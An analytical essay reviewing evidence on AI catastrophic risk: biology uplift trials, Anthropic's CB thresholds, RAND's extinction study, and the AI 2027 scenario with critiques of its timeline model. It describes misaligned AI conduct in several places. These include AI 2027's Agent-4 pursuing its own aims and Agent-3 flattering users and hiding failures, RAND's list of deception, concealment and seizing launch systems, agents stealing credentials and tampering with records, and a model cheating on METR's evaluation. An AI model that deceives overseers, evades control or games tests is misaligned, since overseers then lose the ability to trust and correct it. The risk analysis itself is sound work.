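OpenAI published a larger study in early 2024. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, who completed written tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. The people with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Walsh argued that neither this study nor RAND's settled the question and that both were better used to guide the design of the next experiment.

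Few companies followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial involving human participants. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, but the trial did not test whether participants could carry them out.

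### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices with the practical laboratory work in this scenario. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants attempted five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus, and the main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. The assessors did not know which group the work came from.

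Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The secondary results mostly favor AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that the AI models gave a modest benefit but did not substantially increase completion of the whole sequence.

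The participants' own accounts are consistent with a modest benefit from AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI lowered their estimates of how much it helped them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models most did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

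A null result is strong evidence only against effects that the trial was likely to detect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If the 40% had been right, about 31 of the 77 people with AI would have finished. Only four did, so the trial is strong evidence against an effect of that size, but weak evidence against a smaller one. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

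The trial's setting, participants and models also limit what can be concluded from it. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, set anything up or join the tasks into one project. This made the tasks easier than a real attack, but it also removed stages at which AI might have helped. People with more practice using AI might get more out of the same models. An average over 77 volunteers is also weak evidence about the rare person with unusual talent and persistence, who matters more to the scenario than the typical undergraduate. The models date from mid-2025 and are several generations old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case with frontier models.

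The experts had expected much more uplift than the results showed. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
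|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups could also be due to chance. Still, policy on this scenario has relied heavily on expert judgment, and here the experts overestimated both what novices could do alone and what AI would add.

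### From laboratory skill to annual risk

Governments want to know how likely an epidemic is, but a laboratory trial measures only one step toward it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study that tried to estimate that likelihood. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters for the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, or about one such epidemic in 330 years. Their median rose to 1.5%, or about one in 67 years, when they were asked to assume that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in virology experiments.

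Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. The experts had underestimated how quickly AI would pass the written test, while participants in a similar survey later overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. These errors are compatible because a model can answer experts' questions well without making a novice competent.

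When Parry and colleagues surveyed their panel, months after o3 had met the condition, the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, not near the 1.5% implied by the earlier experts' view of a high test score. The comparison is rough because the panels differed and the later question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Many in the second panel may not have known about o3's score. A milestone may also seem more alarming as a hypothesis than after a model has passed it and no epidemic has followed.

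A quarter of the second panel's members put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Learning the trial's result changed their estimates only a little. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The panel also forecast how a repeat of the trial would affect its estimate of the risk. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI users' success rate stayed at 5%. A fivefold increase in their success rate would therefore slightly more than double the estimated risk. One simple reading is that a third of the 0.3% depends on novices' laboratory skill and the rest does not, since 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%. The rest would include accidents in professional laboratories, which the survey counted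 as human-caused. The panel may not have reasoned this way, but the arithmetic shows why a large change in trial results need not imply an equally large change in risk. This is also a good example of hypothesis use, because the forecasters stated in advance which result would change their estimate and by how much.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* describes a risk model that starts from a similar condition. If AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The model converts this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The yearly average therefore represents a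 small chance of an enormous loss, and Kaplan and Garrick warned against judging such risks only by the product of probability and loss. Hong and colleagues found no sign that mid-2025 models produced the assumed 10-point increase, since the AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the other group's.

### How the scenario became a company threshold

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter protections against help with weapons. It called this a precaution, because better scores on its evaluations meant it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In Karnofsky's terms, Anthropic applied the protections (Y) because it could not show that the dangerous capability (X) was absent. This is a lower bar than showing that X is present, and it makes sense when the harm could be vast and the tests are crude.

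By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds. A model at CB-1 can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons, which is close to the original scenario. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a well-resourced team that lacks only some very rare expertise. Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, so its published judgments depend on whether a model has reached CB-2, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about that.

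Those judgments have become harder. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* placed the new Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic revised the threshold for novel weapons in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, again reports CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic based this largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, a separate model it had assessed earlier that month. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model. These weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

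In November Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, although the measurements had changed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main ones in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that experts without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work submitted in one test, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In two exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

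Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that nobody outside the company knows what number would have changed its answer. Each model is somewhat better than the last, and each time the company decides the improvement was not enough. Mowshowitz expects that a model will at some point overcome the remaining weaknesses, and doubts that comparing it with earlier models would reveal such a step change in advance. This kind of comparison can indeed miss a sudden jump. It works while progress is gradual, but even then small steps can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming.

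*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticized how the company reached it. The judgment depended on subjective grading that may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other dangers. One automated test may also have given the model fewer resources than the human experts it was compared with, which would make the model look weaker than it is. A published threshold does little to commit a company if outsiders can't see the number that triggers it or most of the evidence.

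### Whether the attention was justified

Sceptics can argue that the evidence does not match the response. RAND and OpenAI found no significant uplift in planning, Hong and colleagues found none on their main laboratory measure, and the experts whose worry helped drive the policy had overestimated what novices would achieve. Meanwhile, the restrictions affect legitimate scientists every day. An anonymous biologist, in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, accuses Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on weak public evidence. The biologist fears that regulators will copy the company's safeguards and hold back new medicines, and says that the original restrictions on Fable 5, its generally available model, would block questions about personal health or undergraduate coursework. Anthropic has since eased those restrictions. According to Help Net Security's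 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked biology requests about 40% less often than the previous version. It still blocks most biology research tasks, and organisations that want fuller access can apply to a verification programme.

Those who defend the attention given to this scenario argue that the stakes are high enough, on GovAI's figures, for even a small probability of the condition being met to justify considerable expense. They can also argue that good trials are slow. OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models while Hong and colleagues were running their trial, so by the time the paper appeared in February 2026, its results described an earlier generation. A rule that waited for such evidence would always be out of date. An if-then commitment avoids this by settling the response in advance. Some lawmakers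 have since begun to require developers to consider scenarios of this sort.

Both sides are partly right. The stakes justify testing, preparation and safeguards that have few downsides if the scenario proves wrong. One such safeguard is screening orders for synthetic genetic material, which hinders attackers whether or not they learned anything from AI. The median expert in the 2025 study thought that this screening, together with protections against tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, would reduce the annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% in a world where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. But no public trial has shown that AI has already given novices this ability, and the stakes do not justify claiming that it has.

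Broad blocks on biology are harder to defend or reject, because their drawbacks are real and their benefit depends on what current models do for current users. Repeating the laboratory trial with 2026 models would provide better evidence of what the models do for users than another written test. The panel surveyed by Parry and colleagues expects little change. Its median forecast is that 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The trial could settle part of the dispute if Anthropic and its competitors stated beforehand which results would lead them to relax or tighten their restrictions.

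## RAND's attempt to construct an AI extinction scenario

Trials of AI uplift stop long before anybody dies, so they cannot test the last step of an extinction scenario, the step from catastrophe to the death of everyone. This is also the step for which Shah gave no mechanism. Three researchers at RAND, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examined it in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer summarised the work for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

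The team hypothesised that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute this. They defined extinction as the death of every human, so the collapse of civilisation did not count. They asked whether AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would try. This let them avoid the dispute about what AI systems will want and work on physical questions, such as how much farmland the world's nuclear weapons could contaminate. They gave no probability of extinction because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

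### Warheads, pathogens and gases

The team chose three threats that people already regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

For nuclear war, the RAND team assumed a worst case in which AI launches all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team concluded that some people would most likely survive and could rebuild the population. The meteor comparison is only suggestive, because it doesn't show how much ash humans could survive.

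According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report also considered how AI might bring about a launch, whether by being given a role in launch decisions, deceiving officials, or seizing control of the systems. These routes affect how likely a nuclear war is but not the number of survivors, since the calculation already assumes that every warhead is used.

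A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 8,000, a disease would have to kill 99.9999% of humanity, including people who had isolated themselves. Still, the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality and that AI could spread them quickly around the world. AI would then have to reach the isolated communities or kill them in some other way. The team could neither establish that this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

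The team judged that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases that are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimated that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. Being numerous and dispersed, which protects people against weapons that have to reach them, would not help because everyone shares one atmosphere. The report called this case "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in the passage that The Sociable quotes, but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental. AI would have to organise production on a huge scale and hide it from international monitoring.

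### Did the hypothesis survive?

One good counterexample would refute the claim that no scenario exists, and the gases come close to being one. The study showed that they are a physical means of extinction, but the hypothesis was about AI, and the study did not show that AI could get them made unnoticed. The result therefore depends heavily on the word "conclusively", because under that standard every unresolved case counts in the hypothesis's favour. If the team had started from the opposite claim, that AI conclusively cannot cause extinction, its findings on pathogens and gases would have left that claim unproven too.

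The failure of all three methods would not have confirmed the hypothesis, since a fourth might work. A month later, the Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to these methods. Vermeer mentions people who expect a superintelligence to use novel technology such as nanotechnology, but the study kept to threats whose effects researchers can already estimate. Its figures can therefore be checked, but it did not test the more exotic scenarios.

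Adding more methods would help, though no list is likely to be complete. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers ways that everyone might die but explicitly leaves out infertility and falling birth rates. Pathways like these are slow and need no weapon, so a search that begins with weapons will tend to miss them.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines the argument that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause human extinction, and asks what properties a model must have to be useful for evaluating that argument. RAND's cases are a poor test of the argument because they involve an AI that is trying to kill everyone, whereas in the paperclip story people die as a side effect. Vermeer does say that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. For the gases, the reasoning is that production on that scale would have to be hidden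 from people, which requires intent. This assumes that people who noticed the danger could still stop it.

### Four capabilities as warning signs

Having worked through the cases, the team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

1. the objective of causing it;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide its actions for long enough;
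4. the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The same four appear under every method, like the shared steps in the earlier example of three pathways, so denying an AI one of them blocks all three methods. A government that sees one developing also learns something about all three, without having to guess which weapon an AI would choose. This is the study's most useful result, and it doesn't depend on whether the nuclear calculation is right.

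The list fits some scenarios better than others. The Sociable reports only three minimum requirements for the gas scenario: organising the manufacturing, concealing it and having the objective. Survival without human maintainers is missing, possibly because gases that last for centuries would go on heating the planet after the AI had shut down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that one consequential action can start a process that continues without further AI involvement. Survival without maintainers matters much more for pathogens, because somebody has to reach the survivors. AI's inability to run power stations by itself is therefore less reassuring for the gas scenario, the one method RAND judged physically sufficient.

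The report says that extinction would be implausible unless "an actor" intended it. That actor could be a person giving instructions to an obedient AI system, in which case tests of the system's own goals would not reveal a problem.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) listed what AI would still have to get much better at before such scenarios became possible: planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND also lists concealment and access. Resisting shutdown is less demanding than operating without maintainers, since a system that nobody can switch off still needs electricity and repairs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed early forms of access and concealment when they acquired credentials and tampered with records, but they did so on computers and controlled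 no factories or weapons.

RAND's list does not specify the level of each capability at which somebody should act. Persuasion, for instance, is a matter of degree, and any fluent chatbot has some ability to persuade. Governments can use the list to decide which four capabilities to monitor, but without thresholds like those that AI companies set for biological weapons, they have no set point at which to respond.

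*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) reused three of the four capabilities to describe the kind of AI that might justify extreme countermeasures. It left out persuasion and broadened the objective to any goals that lead an AI to threaten people on a large scale. The paper considered detonating nuclear weapons in space to disable electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. None looked reliable, and Vermeer concluded that preventing such a situation was paramount.

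### Counting only extinction

RAND made its question precise by considering only extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from two other permanent outcomes, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and argue that evidence for one of these three outcomes does not establish another. An AI able to destroy the world's institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors, which is what RAND looked for.

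The price is that a reassuring answer about extinction says little about total risk. Sienicki and Sienicki write the risk that runs through a catastrophe as

p × (1 − Q)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability, once it has happened, of avoiding all three permanent outcomes. Take some invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is 2%, and that such a catastrophe has a 1% chance of ending in extinction and a further 30% chance of leaving survivors who can never rebuild. The extinction risk is then 0.02%, but the risk of either outcome is 0.62%, or 31 times as high. A gradual loss of human influence, with no catastrophe at all, would come on top of that.

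This makes it hard to compare RAND's finding with surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), one of the best-known surveys, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher could give that a high probability and still agree with RAND that killing everyone would be very hard. Axios notes the same ambiguity in "p(doom)", popular shorthand for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, which some people use for extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

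### Using several methods together

The team analysed each method separately but acknowledged that "a capable adversarial actor might choose to employ multiple methods together" (quoted in The Sociable). A disease would not have to be as lethal if the attacker had another way of killing the survivors. The report adds that a small population living in the ruins of society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could survive the attack but die out later.

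This weakens the conclusion about nuclear weapons in particular. RAND found that they would leave survivors if used alone, but they might still add to the deaths from another attack. If one person in 10,000 survived one catastrophe and one in 1,000 survived a second, independent one, only about 800 of eight billion people would remain, fewer than the few thousand that RAND considered enough.

However, independence is a doubtful assumption, because people remote enough to survive one catastrophe may well survive the other too, which would leave more than 800 alive. Hunger and the loss of medicine would lower the number. RAND did not model these effects, so its three separate conclusions do not show whether a combined attack could cause extinction.

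### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection is that an AI could take control of the world first and cause extinction afterwards. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, and instead show enough force to make resistance seem pointless. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then use any method and take any length of time to cause extinction, so the difficulty of killing everyone in a single campaign would hardly matter.

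One answer is that this changes the question, because RAND asked whether particular methods could kill everyone, and control of the world does not make a warhead more destructive. That is a sound defence of the calculations, but the question in the public article's title is whether AI could really kill off humans, and the order of events matters a great deal to that broader question.

Most of RAND's four requirements would change if an AI were already in control. It would already have the physical systems and little need to hide, and it could keep human workers for as long as it needed maintenance. It might not even need the objective of causing extinction, since nobody could stop an industrial project that was making the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. Some of the requirements would still apply earlier in the pathway, because an AI would presumably need access and persuasion to gain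 control in the first place.

The Observatory's argument also has a gap between loss of control and catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers have described the pathways from one to the other only in broad strokes, and that losing control need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. But "loss of control" covers both software that nobody can delete and an AI that rules the world, and the virus comparison fits the first much better. The Rotterdam example has a similar weakness, because Germany had an army in the country when the Dutch surrendered, and the objection doesn't specify what an AI would have instead. On the other hand, the occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, and nobody would be left to free a conquered world.

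RAND has since examined loss of control as a separate scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI really was responsible. The scenario stipulated that the agents had already spread widely, so the exercise is not evidence that they could. It does suggest that recovering control would be difficult, which is a premise of the Observatory's argument.

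The two sides also disagree about policy. Vermeer rejects halting AI development over a highly uncertain catastrophe, because people value the benefits, while the Observatory considers a wait-and-see approach irresponsible. The extinction study cannot settle this, since it estimated neither the probability of catastrophe nor the value of the benefits. It better supports Vermeer's other recommendations: reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. Those measures would make extinction harder to cause, whether the attacker was an AI, a person or both.

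## AI 2027: a narrative forecast and the attention it drew

RAND's researchers examined whether an AI could kill everyone, and assumed that somebody had built one able to try. A month earlier, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had published *AI 2027*, a story about how such an AI might be built. *AI 2027* describes month by month how AI takes over AI research during 2027 and far exceeds human abilities by December. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over concerns that it was acting recklessly, and then founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record; Thomas Larsen, who had done safety research at MIRI; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

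The central mechanism is a feedback loop. A company uses AI to do AI research, which produces better AI, which does the research faster. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the leading company is a fictional one called OpenBrain, and the main pathway runs as follows:

1. OpenBrain trains its models to be especially good at AI research.
2. In March 2027 its model Agent-3 can do any coding job as well as the company's best engineer, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies.
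3. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its copies make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.
4. Training has mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks, and for seeming honest where nobody could check. It now has aims of its own and plans to make its successor loyal to itself.
5. Researchers find signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks them. A committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

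The story then splits into a "race" ending, in which the committee carries on and the AI eventually kills everyone, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control. Spies, cyberattacks and a possible war over Taiwan also appear, but they matter mainly because they make everyone hurry, so AI 2027 is still largely a single-pathway scenario.

### Forecast and illustration

Kokotajlo and colleagues complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and they wanted predictions concrete enough "to evaluate years later who was right". They also offered prizes for rival scenarios. In August 2021, Kokotajlo had written a similar but shorter scenario that correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander had earlier published several takeover stories on Astral Codex Ten, with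 Kokotajlo's help, but these were mainly meant to illustrate how people think about the subject and gave no dates against which anyone could score them.

Some parts of *AI 2027* are much closer to forecasts than others. For 2025 and 2026, the writers mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, they had to guess how much AI would speed up its own development, and they thought progress that year could plausibly be five times faster or slower than they described. By the scenario's October 2027, they were guessing at the strategy of AI systems smarter than themselves, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

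The writers reached the race ending by repeatedly asking what seemed most plausible next. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the committee's decision and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, which makes that ending conditional in Bales's sense. They didn't recommend either ending as a plan.

When *AI 2027* was published, its writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later, so they thought AGI would more likely than not take longer. The website has carried a note explaining this since November 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

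### Dates and multipliers

Evidence could count against many of the scenario's claims. The most important ones are about when AI reaches certain abilities and how much it then speeds up research.

| Date in the scenario | What AI can do | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Helps engineers with coding | 1.5 |
| End of 2026 | Helps more | 1.9 |
| January 2027 | Nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
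| March 2027 | Does all coding better than people | 4 |
| June 2027 | Does most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | Matches the best human AI researchers at all their mental work | 25 |
| September 2027 | Surpasses every human AI researcher | 50 |
| December 2027 | Far surpasses the best human at every mental task | none given |

A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Kokotajlo and colleagues took better algorithms to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from using more computing power, which AI does not speed up in the story, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

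The multiplier also includes time spent waiting for experiments to finish, so Agent-3's copies raise it only to 4, even though they equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. If a shortage of chips for experiments slows research more than AI 2027 assumes, a company could automate all of its coding on schedule without causing an explosion in capabilities.

### The argument over the timeline model

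AI 2027 backed its March 2027 date with a simulation. The simulation's main critic, a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal, examined the code and called the model "pretty bad" in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

The simulation starts from METR's measure of time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In early 2025 the horizon for 80% success was about 15 minutes, and the modellers took it to be doubling every four and a half months. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The time needed for n doublings is then

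t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

where T₀ is the length of the first doubling and α is the reduction. As n grows without limit, t approaches T₀/α, which is 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years from any starting point. titotal cites a Reddit user who changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026. The two main forecasters had each given this curve about a 40% chance of being right, and titotal found little argument for it in their write-up.

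A more general problem is that METR's data contained only 11 points. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data almost equally well. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. With so little data, the forecast depends largely on which curve the forecasters choose.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty and agreed to fix several mistakes, but they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's updated models gave median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030, with a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. Even *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's critique, called the critique phenomenal. The response's author had already set the probability of the disputed curve to about zero when trying out the code.

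titotal showed that the simulation added little support to the date, which is different from showing that the date was wrong, and did not offer a rival forecast. Without the simulation, the forecast depends on the judgement of a few people with good records.

### How the first predictions turned out

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. Measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the graders preferred to average by category.

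The results varied widely. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine. The graders also marked research speed-up as behind schedule, partly because they had overestimated it at the start. After AI 2027 came out, METR reported a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025.

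At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication, would occur about 32 to 51 months after publication. That would move the takeover of research to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. As of February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

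They also listed indicators to watch during 2026, including an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of the year. That horizon has become hard to measure. METR's 50% horizon, which is always longer than its 80% one, rose from about 40 minutes in 2024 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, according to Import AI (2026). But when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

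### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading laboratories, but its effect on the pace of research was disputed, even within one company. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The forecasting company FutureSearch notes that the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists Google DeepMind's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached. Yet in an interview that The News International reported in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains.

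Both statements could be true. The multiplier compares actual progress with the progress that would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Steady progress might mean that AI contributes little, or that it contributes a lot while the remaining problems get harder. Usage figures don't resolve this either. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but added that such numbers "do not measure research progress on their own" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*).

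AI has done poorly on direct tests of research ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time, with no internet access, and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. A more generous reading gives Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower.

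Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper did better but still did not fully match it. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a known idea, as well as coming up with a new one.

Another team gave agents six days and a $3,000 budget to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they were bad at choosing which hypothesis to pursue and at abandoning failed approaches. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that success on tasks with checkable answers does not reliably predict success at research as a whole.

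These tests were small, covering one target method and two papers, and the companies have stronger unreleased models. The pattern of good engineering and poor judgement also fits *AI 2027*, where AI masters coding months before "research taste". But in the scenario's January 2027, Agent-2 already has the taste of a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist, and the tested models seem well short of that. The results are evidence against the scenario's speed and weaker evidence on whether the feedback loop will eventually work.

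### Behaviour under training

The predictions about dishonesty have proved more accurate than the predicted dates. In the scenario, Agent-3 flatters its users, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting. Honesty training reduces the number of incidents, but OpenBrain cannot tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying.

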